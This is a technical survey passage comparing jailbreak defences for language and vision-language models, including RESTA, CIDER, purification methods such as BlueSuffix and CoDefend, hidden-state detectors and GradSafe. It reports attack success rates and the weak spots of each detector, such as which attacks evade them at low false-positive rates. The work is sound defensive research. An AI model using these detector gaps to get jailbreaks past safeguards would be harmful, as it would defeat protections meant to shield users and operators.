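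Zhang, Miao and colleagues put AMIA's inference overhead at about 14%, but give no timing table. The figure is plausible for long answers: if the intention sentence and its labels take 40 tokens, they add about 13% to the decoding time of a 300-token answer. The percentage would be much higher for a one-word answer. The separate encoder also takes memory and time, and it is unclear whether the 14% includes them. Even if the true figure were several times higher, AMIA would add far less overhead than running eight complete variants. It also works without access to the protected model's weights.

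### RESTA: noise inside the model

RESTA (Randomized Embedding Smoothing and Token Aggregation) makes its altered copies inside the model by changing the embeddings, which are the vectors the model uses to represent input tokens. A small change to a word's embedding may preserve most of the meaning, whereas changing a few letters can turn the word into nonsense.

Hase and colleagues designed the original version for text models. It works as follows:

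1. Convert the prompt into embeddings.
2. Make k copies and add random noise to the embeddings of the user's text in each one, leaving the operator's instructions unchanged.
3. Have the model choose the next output token for every copy.
4. Take the most common choice as the next token of the answer, and append it without noise to all the copies.
5. Repeat the vote for the first 20 tokens, then generate the rest of the answer from the clean prompt and those 20 tokens.

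They used ten copies and tried several kinds of noise. Ordinary noise moves an embedding in any direction. "Hard directional" noise only moves it along its own direction, replacing an embedding e with

e + z × e/‖e‖,

where z is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Small values of z make the vector longer or shorter without turning it. "Soft directional" noise favours the vector's larger components but can also turn it.

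The table shows attack success rates with the lighter noise setting listed for each attack. The RS attack uses random search to improve a prompt. Usefulness is the score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the answers with reference answers.

| Model and attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | RESTA | Usefulness, no defence | Usefulness, RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | 94% | 7% | 9% | 61.5% | 57.7% |
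| Vicuna, PAIR | 84.1% | 65.8% | 50% | 61.5% | 60.5% |
| Vicuna, RS | 96% | 68% | 44% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama 2, RS | 69% | 0% | 0% | 51% | 48.9% |

SmoothLLM reduced Vicuna's usefulness score to 27.8%, so RESTA offers a much better trade-off on this measure. But the noise settings differ between rows, and an operator must choose one before knowing which attack will be used. With hard directional noise at σ = 1.0, GCG succeeded 2% of the time and PAIR 30.4%, while usefulness fell to 50.3%. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions such as a word count, fell from 47% to 27.5%.

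Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino extended RESTA to multimodal models in *Directional Embedding Smoothing for Robust Vision Language Models*, a workshop poster from April 2026. Their version adds noise to the combined sequence of visual and text embeddings and votes on every output token. With hard directional noise, it roughly halved the success rate of attacks from JailBreakV-28K.

| Model | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ScienceQA |
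|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.13% → 25.93% | 64.07% → 61.42% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.31% → 28.51% | 71.42% → 69.32% |

Directional noise gave a better trade-off than ordinary noise on both models, but more than a quarter of the attacks still worked. The measured attack success rates depend on the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B. When Hase and colleagues tested that judge on attacks against text models, it classified 36 of 54 failed attacks as successful. If it made similar mistakes here, the rates are too high both with and without the defence. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino leave adaptive attacks to future work.

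They call the method lightweight, but it still repeats most of the computation. Their poster gives neither timings nor the number of copies. If the multimodal version used ten copies, as the text version did, it would take ten times as much computation as running the model undefended, because the model would process the image and the whole answer for every copy. Limiting the vote to 20 tokens would reduce this only to about eight times, since the model would still process the image for all ten copies.

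The delay would be much smaller than JailGuard's, because the model can show each token as soon as the copies have voted on it. In the A100 example, with all the copies in one batch, the first word would appear after about 0.3 seconds. The full answer would take about 3.0 seconds if the copies voted on every token, or 2.5 seconds with a 20-token vote, compared with 2.2 seconds without the defence. These estimates assume a processor with spare capacity.

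## Can a changed image be checked without generating answers?

CIDER, the detector that Xu and colleagues timed against JailGuard, compares an image with cleaned copies before the protected model runs. It uses two encoders and a denoiser, and the model generates no extra answers. Purification also cleans the image, but it passes the cleaned version to the model without testing whether the original was an attack.

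### How CIDER works

Xu and colleagues reason that the pixel changes in an optimised jailbreak image add some of the question's harmful meaning to it. In almost every case in their preliminary test, the optimised image was closer in meaning to a harmful question than a clean image was. The same few optimised images were closer to many different questions, so they seem to carry general harmful meaning rather than the content of one request.

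The similarity alone is a poor test because it also depends on the question. Suppose one harmful question has a similarity of 0.10 to a clean image and 0.15 to an optimised one, while a second question scores 0.18 and 0.23. No single similarity threshold separates the optimised images from the clean ones. But if denoising lowers the similarity by 0.04 for optimised images and 0.01 for clean ones, a threshold of 0.02 on the drop separates them for both questions.

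CIDER measures this drop as follows:

1. It converts the question and the original image into vectors with the encoders of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and calculates their cosine similarity.
2. A diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from images, cleans the image in up to 350 steps. CIDER converts the result into a vector every 50 steps, which gives seven cleaned versions.
3. It flags the input if, for any cleaned version, cos(question, original) − cos(question, cleaned) > τ, where τ is the threshold.
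4. If it flags the input, the user gets a fixed refusal. Otherwise the model receives the question and the original image, not a cleaned one.

All of this happens before the model generates its first word, so it adds about one second whether the answer is short or long.

The method targets optimised images because a denoiser tends to remove fine pixel patterns but preserves legible text. An image containing harmful text is therefore nearly as similar to the question after denoising as before.

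### Results on optimised images

The comparison with JailGuard took its 160 harmful questions from HarmBench, a standard collection of them. With its threshold set to pass 95% of clean images, CIDER detected 79.69% of the 800 attacks, regardless of which model it protected.

No whole number out of 800 gives 79.69%, but 510 out of 640 does, and 640 would be four images for each question. JailGuard's rates in the same comparison fit 800 but not 640, so the two detectors may not have been tested on exactly the same inputs. Either way, the test used many questions but probably only four or five different attack images.

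The attack success rate fell from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. It ended at about 2% on InstructBLIP and 1% on Qwen-VL. If the attacks that CIDER missed on LLaVA had worked as often as the rest, about 12% of all attacks would still have succeeded. CIDER may have done better than this because it uses LLaVA's own encoders, so an image that affects LLaVA strongly may also be easier for CIDER to detect.

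Two further tests used 800 attacks each. CIDER detected 81.37% of the attacks in the first, which took its questions from RedTeam-2K, a larger collection of harmful requests, and 93.87% in the second, which used ImgJP, a different optimisation attack. The table shows attack success rates without and with CIDER.

| Protected model | RedTeam-2K questions | ImgJP attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 29.87% → 1.87% | 61.0% → 3.5% |
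| InstructBLIP | 24.13% → 4.37% | 4.0% → 1.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 43.75% → 15.63% | 52.5% → 4.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 10.62% → 2.37% | 6.5% → 0% |

A detection rate alone doesn't show how many attacks succeed. With the RedTeam-2K questions, CIDER missed 149 attacks. Since it refuses everything it flags, any attack that still succeeds must be one of those 149. Of these, 125 succeeded on MiniGPT-4 and 15 on LLaVA.

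### The cost to ordinary questions

CIDER lowered the models' scores on MM-Vet, a test of general image skills, by about 30%. Scores for recognition, knowledge and language generation fell most, while those for reading text, spatial awareness and mathematics changed little.

Xu and colleagues suspect that refusing outright is too strict, and propose several thresholds for different kinds of content. But that strictness can't explain the size of the loss. If CIDER flagged 5% of ordinary requests and each refusal scored zero, the score should fall by roughly 5%, so a 30% fall suggests that CIDER flagged closer to 30% of them.

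The way the threshold was set may explain the gap. The 95% pass rate comes from clean photographs paired with harmful questions. Those questions have little to do with the pictures, so denoising had little similarity to remove. An ordinary user asks about something in the picture, so the question and image start out closer in meaning, and blurring the relevant details could lower their similarity enough to cross the threshold.

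If the false positive rate on ordinary requests is about 30%, CIDER would catch about 80 attacks and flag 2,970 harmless requests out of 10,000 requests that include 100 attacks. At the nominal 5% rate, it would flag 495 harmless requests. Either number is far too high for a service that refuses every flagged request.

The choice of denoiser makes a smaller difference. Xu and colleagues also tried non-local means, a traditional filter that averages each pixel with others whose surroundings look similar. Across four models, the average attack success rate was 5.13% with the filter and 3.16% with the diffusion model. Most of the difference came from LLaVA, where 8.12% of attacks succeeded with the filter and none with the diffusion model. Average MM-Vet scores were slightly lower with the filter (17.2 against 18.5), perhaps because the filter removes more of the detail needed to answer ordinary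 questions.

### Newer attacks and models

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested CIDER on three models and five attacks. The harmless inputs were 400 questions about images from SEED-Bench, a general test for multimodal models. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
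|---|---|---|---|
| VAJM: optimised image | 0.349 | 0.844 | 0.427 |
| UMK: optimised image and text | 0.326 | 0.502 | 0.131 |
| HADES: constructed and optimised image | 0.598 | 0.740 | 0.565 |
| JOOD: input changed into an unfamiliar form | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.764 |
| MML: content encoded across image and text | 0.241 | 0.254 | 0.207 |
| Average | 0.451 | 0.616 | 0.418 |

The score of 0.349 for VAJM on LLaVA-1.6 is poor, even though CIDER's developers used this attack in their main test. Scores below 0.5 mean that harmless requests tended to lose more similarity than attacks did. This would be expected if ordinary questions match their pictures and harmful questions don't, and it fits the loss on MM-Vet.

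At a false positive rate of 1%, CIDER caught an average of 2.4% of attacks on LLaVA-1.6, 4.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 1.3% on CogVLM. Replacing the harmless questions with a newer version of MM-Vet lowered the average AUROC on all three models.

Liang and colleagues were presenting a rival detector, so they had less reason than CIDER's developers to optimise CIDER's performance. Their setup may also have differed from the original. CIDER's scores shouldn't depend on the protected model when the inputs are the same, yet its AUROC on the ready-made HADES dataset ranged from 0.565 to 0.740 across models. They may have used each model's own encoders instead of LLaVA-1.5's.

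CIDER still took only 0.75 to 1.38 seconds per input, compared with 15 to 21 seconds for JailGuard in the same test. JailGuard's average AUROC was higher than CIDER's on LLaVA-1.6 and CogVLM but lower on Qwen2.5-VL. Neither detector came close to what a public service would need.

CIDER isn't designed to catch plainly legible harmful text, and Xu and colleagues are uncertain how effective it is against attacks that don't rely on optimisation. An operator can check images containing such text by having the protected model transcribe them and passing the transcription to a guard model. The protected model generates a transcription, but not an answer to the request. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Blind, Not Weak* that text-only guard models blocked none of the harmful requests rendered as images, but blocked 67 to 90% when given a transcription. Transcription also increased the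 share of borderline but harmless requests they blocked by 9 to 70 percentage points, depending on the guard model.

### Answering the cleaned image

An operator could avoid refusals by cleaning the image and letting the model answer. Xu and colleagues tried this with a variant of CIDER that passes the denoised image to the model whenever it detects an attack. The variant hardly affected MM-Vet scores but gave much weaker protection. Much of CIDER's protection therefore comes from refusing.

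Purification applies the same idea to every image, with no detection step. DiffPure, a widely used purifier from 2022, first adds random noise to the image in small steps:

xₛ = √αₛ × xₛ₋₁ + √(1 − αₛ) × ε,

where xₛ is the image after step s, ε is fresh random noise, and αₛ sets how much of the previous image remains. The noise drowns out the attacker's small pixel changes. A diffusion model then removes noise step by step, reconstructing a natural image from the shapes and colours that survived. If DiffPure adds too little noise, the attack survives as well. If it adds too much, the model has to invent details that were in the original photograph.

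The denoising time is the number of steps multiplied by the time for one run through the diffusion network. Assuming 20 milliseconds per run, 50 steps would add one second before the first word. As with CIDER, this delay doesn't depend on the length of the answer, so it matters most for quick questions with one-word replies.

Purification never refuses an input, so it has no false positive rate in the usual sense. The equivalent is the damage it does to ordinary images, which affects every user.

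### BlueSuffix: cleaning the image and rewriting the text

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BlueSuffix*, combine an image purifier with two changes to the text. The method, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, works in four steps:

1. DiffPure cleans the image.
2. A language model, either GPT-4o or the open Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewrites the user's text. It keeps the meaning but adds detail, and may point out that the request could be malicious.
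3. A small language model, GPT-2, writes a short suffix to go after the rewritten text.
4. The protected model answers the cleaned image, the rewritten text and the suffix.

Zhao and colleagues trained the suffix generator by trial and error on LLaVA. A judge model gave each resulting answer a reward R of 1 if it was harmless and 0 if it was harmful, and training maximised the average of

R − β × D(π ‖ π₀).

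Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained generator π and the original GPT-2 model π₀, and β sets its weight. The penalty keeps the suffixes close to ordinary language, so that the generator doesn't end up repeating one effective phrase.

The table shows attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The safety prompt is an instruction optimised to steer the model towards refusing harmful requests. BAP combines harmful text rewritten by ChatGPT with an optimised image that works for any question.

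| Attack | Attacker alters | No defence | DiffPure | DiffPure and safety prompt | BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAJM | Image | 57.5% | 42.5% | 35.0% | 0% |
| ImgJP | Image | 75.0% | 45.0% | 19.0% | 0% |
| GCG | Text | 60.0% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Text | 80.0% | 80.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| BAP | Both | 61.0% | 32.5% | 11.8% | 4.7% |

DiffPure alone stopped only some of the image attacks and, as expected, almost none of the text attacks. It did much better on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2024, cutting BAP's success rate from about 41% to 1–3%. Purification seems to work best when the model already tends to refuse weakened attacks.

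The zero success rates are less certain than they look. The VAJM test used only 40 questions, so finding no successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. GPT-4o also judged both the training and test answers, so the generator was trained to get good ratings from the same model that later scored it.

Zhao and colleagues removed components in turn and found that the text changes accounted for much of the reduction in attack success. Against BAP on LLaVA, rewriting alone reduced attack success to 22.4% and the suffix alone to 22.6%. Using both reduced it to 15.4%, and adding the image purifier reduced it to 4.7%. However, rewriting sometimes produced a stronger jailbreak than the original text.

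The paper argues that the suffix uses both image and text. As evidence, it reports that mutual information, the amount that the inputs reveal about the answer, was 4.37 without the suffix and 4.47 with it on 50 examples. This is weak evidence, because in theory mutual information can never fall when an input is added. The suffix generator also receives only the rewritten text, so the image influences it only indirectly, through the answers that earned rewards during training.

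In an adaptive test, the attacker ran BAP again on inputs that BlueSuffix had already processed, and attack success rose only from 4.65% to 5.64%. A harder test would optimise the image through the purifier, keeping only the changes that remain after purification.

To test harmless requests, Zhao and colleagues paired 500 text prompts from AlpacaEval with harmless images. The share of satisfactory answers fell from 81.6% to 78.0% with BlueSuffix, and to 78.8% with DiffPure alone. The test shows that rewriting does little damage to the text. However, people can answer AlpacaEval prompts without a picture, so the test barely measures whether the model can still read a chart or a street sign after purification.

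The paper gives no timings. Based on the A100 example, if Llama-3-8B turns a 60-token question into 120 tokens, rewriting would add roughly a fifth to the computation of a 300-token answer and delay the first word by about a second. Image cleaning could run at the same time, since neither step depends on the other's result. GPT-2 can generate the suffix only after the text is rewritten, but it is small enough to add little overhead. The protected model still generates only one answer.

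### CoDefend and the damage to clean images

*CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) addresses the damage that DiffPure does to images. DiffPure's diffusion model was trained only on natural images, without examples of attacks. CoDefend trains an image-editing model, InstructPix2Pix, on pairs of attacked images and their clean originals. The editor learns to reproduce the original from the attacked image and an instruction to remove the adversarial noise. It works on a compressed version of the image, which takes less computation than denoising every pixel.

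A fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B model then writes a protective prefix for the user's question. The protected model receives the cleaned image, the prefix and the question, and answers once.

Zhu and colleagues measured the damage to clean images by comparing captions before and after purification. Higher scores mean the captions are closer in meaning.

| Purification | BLIP | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
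| None | 92.8 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| DiffPure | 83.8 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| CoDefend, image only | 88.7 | 87.6 | 91.0 |
| CoDefend, image and prefix | 88.8 | 87.8 | 91.1 |

DiffPure lowered the scores by 10 to 17%, and CoDefend by 4 to 6%. DiffPure ran with its standard settings for ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects, so a tuned version might lower the scores less. Still, these losses are much larger than we would expect from the AlpacaEval test, which supports the view that BlueSuffix's test on harmless prompts didn't depend enough on the images.

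The attacks in these experiments make a model describe a picture wrongly or answer a question about it incorrectly. They are not jailbreaks in the usual sense, and Zhu and colleagues did not test requests for harmful content. On attacks that aim for a particular wrong caption, both CoDefend and DiffPure reduced the success rate to 0%, so CoDefend's advantage is that it preserves more of the picture.

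Question answering shows this more clearly. Zhu and colleagues trained CoDefend on one attack and tested it on others. Against one unseen attack, TRANSFER, BLIP's accuracy was 53.5% undefended, 74.8% with DiffPure and 89.0% with CoDefend's image purifier. Against two others, DiffPure was worse than no defence, lowering BLIP's accuracy from 50.4% to 44.5% and from 61.8% to 50.4%.

The text prefix was less reliable. Compared with cleaning the image alone, adding the prefix reduced BLIP's accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points on all three unseen attacks, although it helped slightly on BLIP-2. An operator might therefore do better with the purifier alone, which would also avoid running a second language model.

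Zhu and colleagues call the overhead modest but acknowledge a "non-negligible latency", and they report no times. LLaMA-2-7B is about as large as the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so each prefix token takes about as long to generate as an answer token. A 30-token prefix would therefore add roughly 10% to the decoding time of a 300-token answer. The diffusion steps would add more time, and the user would wait for both before seeing the first word.

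## Can the model's internal signals replace repeated answers?

CIDER and purification put another program in front of the protected model. An operator who has the model's weights can instead use values that the model already computes as it processes a request. Such detectors add little computation, and in published comparisons they separate attacks from harmless requests much better than JailGuard does. However, the operator has to fit the detector to each model, usually using example requests.

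### What the model has computed before it answers

During prefill, each layer of the language model produces a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state. A hidden state can draw on all the tokens before it, so the last token's hidden state reflects both the image and the question. The model uses this hidden state to choose the first word of its answer. Refusals and compliant answers usually begin differently, so it should contain information about whether the model is about to refuse.

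A successful jailbreak changes the model's output, but the earlier layers may still carry signs that the request is harmful. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on each layer of three models to estimate how likely a request was to be harmful. The training data contained ordinary and openly harmful requests but no jailbreaks. When they tested jailbreaks, the average estimates fell between those for harmless and openly harmful requests, so the attacks had weakened the signs of harm in the middle of the network without removing them.

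Reading these signs takes very little arithmetic. In the running example of a 7-billion-weight model, processing an image and question of 636 tokens takes about 9 × 10¹² operations. A linear classifier multiplies one vector of 4,096 numbers by 4,096 weights and adds the results, which takes about 8,000 operations. The detector can also decide before decoding starts, so the model does not have to generate answers to flagged requests. In the A100 example, decoding starts about 0.03 seconds into a 2.2-second answer.

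### Representational contrastive scoring

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, published in December 2025, compares a request's hidden state with those of known harmful and harmless examples. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the layer where harmful and harmless requests are furthest apart.
2. Take the hidden state of the request's last token at that layer.
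3. Use a small neural network, the projection, to reduce this vector to 256 numbers.
4. Measure whether the result is closer to the harmful or the harmless examples.

To choose the layer, the researchers used 100 pairs of almost identically worded prompts, one harmful and one harmless, so that differences in topic and style would not be mistaken for differences in safety. They scored every layer on the width of the gap between the two classes, how tightly each class clusters, and the distance between the class averages relative to the spread within each class. The best layers were in the middle of the network, at 14 to 16 of the 32 layers in LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B. These scores correlated above 0.8 with how well the detector worked at each layer. The search takes less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

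Averaging the hidden states of all tokens, instead of using only the last token's, lowered AUROC at layer 16 of LLaVA-v1.6 from 0.977 to 0.727. Most of a request's tokens describe the picture or the context, so averaging probably obscures the few that carry information about safety.

The projection is trained on two objectives. The first pulls examples from the same dataset together and pushes different datasets apart. The second, weighted about five times as heavily, moves the average harmful and average harmless examples apart until they are separated by a set margin. Without the projection, accuracy on LLaVA-v1.6 fell from 92.0% to 85.3%, but AUROC fell only from 0.977 to 0.961. The raw hidden states therefore already rank requests quite well, and the projection mainly makes it easier to find a threshold that works on new data.

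There are two versions of the final step. The nearest-neighbour version calculates

score = distance to the 50th-nearest harmless example − distance to the 50th-nearest harmful example.

It uses the 50th example instead of the nearest so that a few odd examples can't decide the result. The cluster version treats each dataset as a bell-shaped cloud with mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes the cloud's width in each direction. It measures the distance from a projected request z to a cloud as

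D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)],

so a given distance counts for less in directions where the cloud is wide. The score is the distance to the closest harmless cloud minus the distance to the closest harmful one. In both versions, a higher score means a more suspicious request.

Subtracting the two distances helps the detector avoid flagging harmless requests that are merely unusual. Suppose a question about an X-ray is 1.1 units from the harmless examples, while ordinary questions are about 0.4 units away. A detector that used only harmless examples would flag it. But if the question is 1.2 units from the harmful examples, the contrastive score is −0.1 and the request can pass.

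### Data, results and cost

The researchers fitted the detector on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful examples. Only 218 of the harmless examples included images. The harmful ones included 550 image attacks from JailBreakV-28K. The researchers held back all of that dataset's FigStep attacks to test whether the detector recognises a new kind of attack.

The test set contains 1,000 harmless and 900 harmful inputs. Of the harmful ones, 550 are text only, 200 use optimised images and 150 are the held-back FigStep attacks. The results below are averages over 20 training runs, using layer 16 of LLaVA-v1.6 and layer 21 of the other two models. Each cell gives recall followed by the false positive rate. GradSafe is a gradient-based detector.

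| Detector | LLaVA-v1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, nearest neighbours | 94.1% / 10.1% | 96.1% / 17.8% | 97.5% / 15.5% |
| Contrastive, clusters | 97.2% / 15.2% | 98.1% / 24.8% | 95.2% / 17.0% |
| GradSafe | 96.9% / 64.9% | 85.1% / 44.7% | 92.9% / 54.7% |
| JailGuard | 86.0% / 35.3% | 64.1% / 51.9% | 60.0% / 21.6% |

On LLaVA-v1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, both contrastive versions caught more attacks than JailGuard and flagged fewer harmless requests. On InternVL3, their advantage was mostly in catching more attacks.

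Even so, a false positive rate of 10% is too high for a public service. If one request in 100 were an attack, only about 9% of the requests that the nearest-neighbour version flags on LLaVA-v1.6 would be attacks. The researchers chose the threshold for a balanced mix of attacks and harmless requests. They argue that, because AUROC is close to 0.99, an operator could require a false positive rate below 1% and still catch most attacks.

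That argument depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores for attacks and harmless requests each followed a bell curve of the same width, an AUROC of 0.986 would mean a recall of about 78% at a 1% false positive rate. With other distributions, recall could be much lower at the same AUROC.

The false positive rate also varied between training runs. For the nearest-neighbour version on LLaVA-v1.6, its standard deviation was 6.1 percentage points, and the best run's rate was only 1.7%. The researchers attribute this variation to the projection, which has about a million weights but was trained on only 2,000 examples, so the result depends heavily on the random starting values. An operator should train the projection several times and compare the results on separate data.

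The detector adds little time. On LLaVA-v1.6, a forward pass over the input took 0.6383 seconds, and the detector added 0.026 seconds with nearest neighbours (about 4.0%) or 0.0355 seconds with clusters (about 5.5%). These percentages compare the added time with the time to read the request, excluding the time to write an answer. If the answer took another five seconds, the cluster version would add only 0.6% to the total.

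Most of those milliseconds are probably software overhead rather than arithmetic, since a projection with a million weights needs about two million operations. The nearest-neighbour search took 4 milliseconds over 2,000 examples, while the search in Azov and colleagues' detector took over a second.

### Learning to Detect

Liang and colleagues' detector, Learning to Detect, needs no jailbreaks for training and doesn't compare requests with stored examples. It works as follows:

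1. At each layer, a linear classifier converts the last token's hidden state e into a probability of harm, sigmoid(w · e + b), where w and b are learned and the sigmoid function squeezes the result between 0 and 1.
2. The detector keeps the layers where this classifier was at least 90% accurate on validation data, and lists their probabilities in a vector S.
3. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and then tries to rebuild it, produces a reconstruction Ŝ.
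4. The anomaly score is the squared distance ‖Ŝ − S‖². The detector flags the request if the score exceeds a threshold.

The autoencoder trains only on harmless requests, so it learns to rebuild the patterns they produce. For example, suppose three layers give an ordinary request probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, and the autoencoder returns 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10. The anomaly score is 0.0005. For an attack with probabilities of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.30, the autoencoder might return the same values as before, and the score would be about 0.50. The threshold for LLaVA-1.6 was 0.253.

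Liang and colleagues trained the classifiers on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and validated them on another 100. They trained the autoencoder on 320 harmless requests and validated it on 80 more. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a list of openly harmful instructions, and the harmless ones from GQA, a set of questions about pictures. An image generator made a matching picture for each text. Training took 14 seconds in total.

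A weakness of this data is that a classifier could separate many of the prompts by form alone, since GQA contains short questions about a scene and AdvBench contains instructions to do something harmful. This may help explain why accuracy passed 90% as early as the fourth layer. Replacing AdvBench with HarmBench barely changed the detector's results, but that test kept the same harmless data.

### Two versions of one study, and why they differ

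Liang and colleagues' work has two versions with slightly different titles. Both describe the same detector and report the same timings, so neither independently confirms the other.

In the main test of the earlier version, Liang and colleagues took harmless questions from SEED-Bench and reported an average AUROC of 0.9999 on all three models. The later version uses MM-Vet v2, which has more varied tasks, and adds a sixth attack. Its average AUROC is 0.982 on LLaVA-1.6, 0.984 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.971 on CogVLM. The choice of harmless questions affects other detectors even more. In the earlier version, making the same change of questions lowered JailGuard's average AUROC on LLaVA-1.6 from 0.729 to 0.481.

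The table shows results from the later version, which used 400 harmless inputs and 400 attacks of each kind. FC-Attack presents a harmful request as a flowchart. The recall columns give the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Attack | AUROC, LLaVA-1.6 | Recall, LLaVA-1.6 | AUROC, Qwen2.5-VL | Recall, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack | 0.990 | 47.7% | 1.000 | 99.9% |
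| JOOD | 0.967 | 44.3% | 0.989 | 81.5% |
| HADES | 0.999 | 98.0% | 0.999 | 98.3% |
| MML | 0.965 | 0% | 0.925 | 0% |
| VAJM | 0.996 | 79.7% | 1.000 | 99.5% |
| UMK | 0.976 | 22.3% | 0.989 | 79.0% |
| Average | 0.982 | 48.7% | 0.984 | 76.4% |

A high AUROC can be misleading. On LLaVA-1.6, MML attacks scored higher than 96% of harmless inputs on average, but the detector caught none of them when it was set to flag only 1% of harmless inputs.

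The default threshold, however, is set so that 90% of about 100 separate harmless inputs pass. The published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, imply that at this threshold the detector caught at least 96% of MML attacks on LLaVA-1.6 while flagging about 6 to 8% of harmless inputs. Nearly all the MML attacks therefore score in a narrow band just below the most unusual harmless requests. One of those harmless requests asked for Python code to draw a similar figure.

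At the 1% setting, the detector would still do much better than JailGuard on realistic traffic. If one request in 100 were an attack, and the six attacks were equally common, about 33% of flagged requests on LLaVA-1.6 and 44% on Qwen2.5-VL would be attacks. JailGuard caught under 2% of attacks at this setting on every model. These estimates are rough because the 1% threshold depends on four or fewer of at most 400 harmless inputs.

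Detection took 0.25 seconds per input on LLaVA-1.6, 0.34 on CogVLM and 0.62 on Qwen2.5-VL, each on one Nvidia A800 processor. The classifiers and autoencoder are tiny, so the forward pass probably takes nearly all of this time. If so, detection would add almost no delay on a server that takes the hidden states from its normal prefill. A server that runs the detector separately would repeat the prefill, and the user would wait 0.25 to 0.62 seconds longer.

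Memory use also depends on how the operator builds the system. The detector needs one hidden state from each of about 32 layers, which together take up 0.25 megabytes. A program that first saves the hidden states of every token would need about 170 megabytes for a 636-token request.

### Gradients as a costlier signal

GradSafe also needs only one request and no generated answer, but it uses gradients instead of hidden states. A gradient describes how each of the model's weights would have to change to make a particular output more likely. GradSafe pairs the request with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradients for that reply. It then compares them with the gradients from known harmful prompts, using only the groups of weights that best separate harmful from harmless examples. In the contrastive-scoring comparison, it used two harmful and two harmless reference prompts.

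To get the gradients, the model has to run a forward pass and then a backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse. A backward pass typically takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, so GradSafe should take about three times as long as a detector that uses only hidden states. Liang and colleagues' timings fit this estimate. GradSafe took 0.85 seconds on LLaVA-1.6 and 1.08 seconds on CogVLM, 3.4 and 3.2 times as long as Learning to Detect. On Qwen2.5-VL it took 0.87 seconds, but it needed so much memory that Liang and colleagues spread it over four processors.

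The extra computation produced uneven results. GradSafe's AUROC for UMK attacks on LLaVA-1.6 was only 0.035, meaning it nearly always rated the attacks as safer than the harmless questions. For MML attacks, its AUROC was at least 0.985 on all three models, and on CogVLM it caught every attack at a 1% false positive rate. Learning to Detect caught none of those CogVLM attacks at the same rate. Running both detectors might cover more attacks, but it would combine their false alarms and require GradSafe's backward pass.

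### Confidence in the first word

A detector can also use the probabilities that the model assigns to its first output token. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that text models were often less confident about this token after a jailbreak than after an ordinary request. They suggest that confidence drops because the jailbreak makes the model's instruction-following training conflict with its safety training, or because it uses a form of input that the safety training didn't cover.

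Free Jailbreak Detection adds two steps to widen the difference in the model's confidence between ordinary requests and attacks. It puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the request, which raises confidence more for ordinary requests. It then divides the model's raw token scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If the highest probability is below a threshold, the detector flags the request.

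The temperature can change which of two requests has the higher confidence. In Chen and colleagues' example, the model gives three tokens raw scores of 10, 9 and 1 for one request, and 10, 8 and 8 for another. At a temperature of 1, the top probabilities are 0.731 and 0.787, so the model seems more confident about the second request. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.619 and 0.576, and the order reverses because the higher temperature gives more weight to the number of plausible alternatives.

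The table shows AUROC for AutoDAN, an attack that evolves a prompt through repeated changes, and for a collection of handwritten jailbreaks. Each pair of numbers compares plain first-token confidence with the full method. The attacks used harmful requests from AdvBench, and the harmless requests came from three text datasets.

| Model | AutoDAN | Handwritten jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.887 → 0.958 | 0.924 → 0.964 |
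| Vicuna 7B | 0.171 → 0.796 | 0.431 → 0.805 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.047 → 0.937 | 0.551 → 0.949 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.771 → 0.747 | 0.627 → 0.844 |

On Vicuna, AutoDAN made the model more confident than ordinary requests did, so the plain signal was reversed. The added instruction and temperature corrected this, but the result depends on choosing them well. Chen and colleagues also developed a version that learns the instruction instead of using a handwritten one, but it needs jailbreak examples for training, which the basic method does not.

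Using the first token's probabilities adds almost no computation, because prefill already produces them. An instruction of about six tokens would add 1% to the prefill of a 636-token request. If the instruction comes before the image, a server can cache it and avoid that extra prefill.

These results are for text models released in 2023, so they are weak evidence about current multimodal models. Images could make first-token confidence a weaker signal. A harmless request to describe a photograph has many acceptable opening words, so the model may give each one a low probability even when it is very unlikely to refuse. An operator would need to test the method on ordinary image questions before relying on it.

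### Checking the answer from the cache

All of these detectors run before the model generates its answer, so they can miss an attack whose harm becomes clear only in the response. *Test-Time Immunization* checks the finished answer instead. It runs a specially trained token through the network after the answer and uses the key-value cache, so the model doesn't have to process the request or the answer again.

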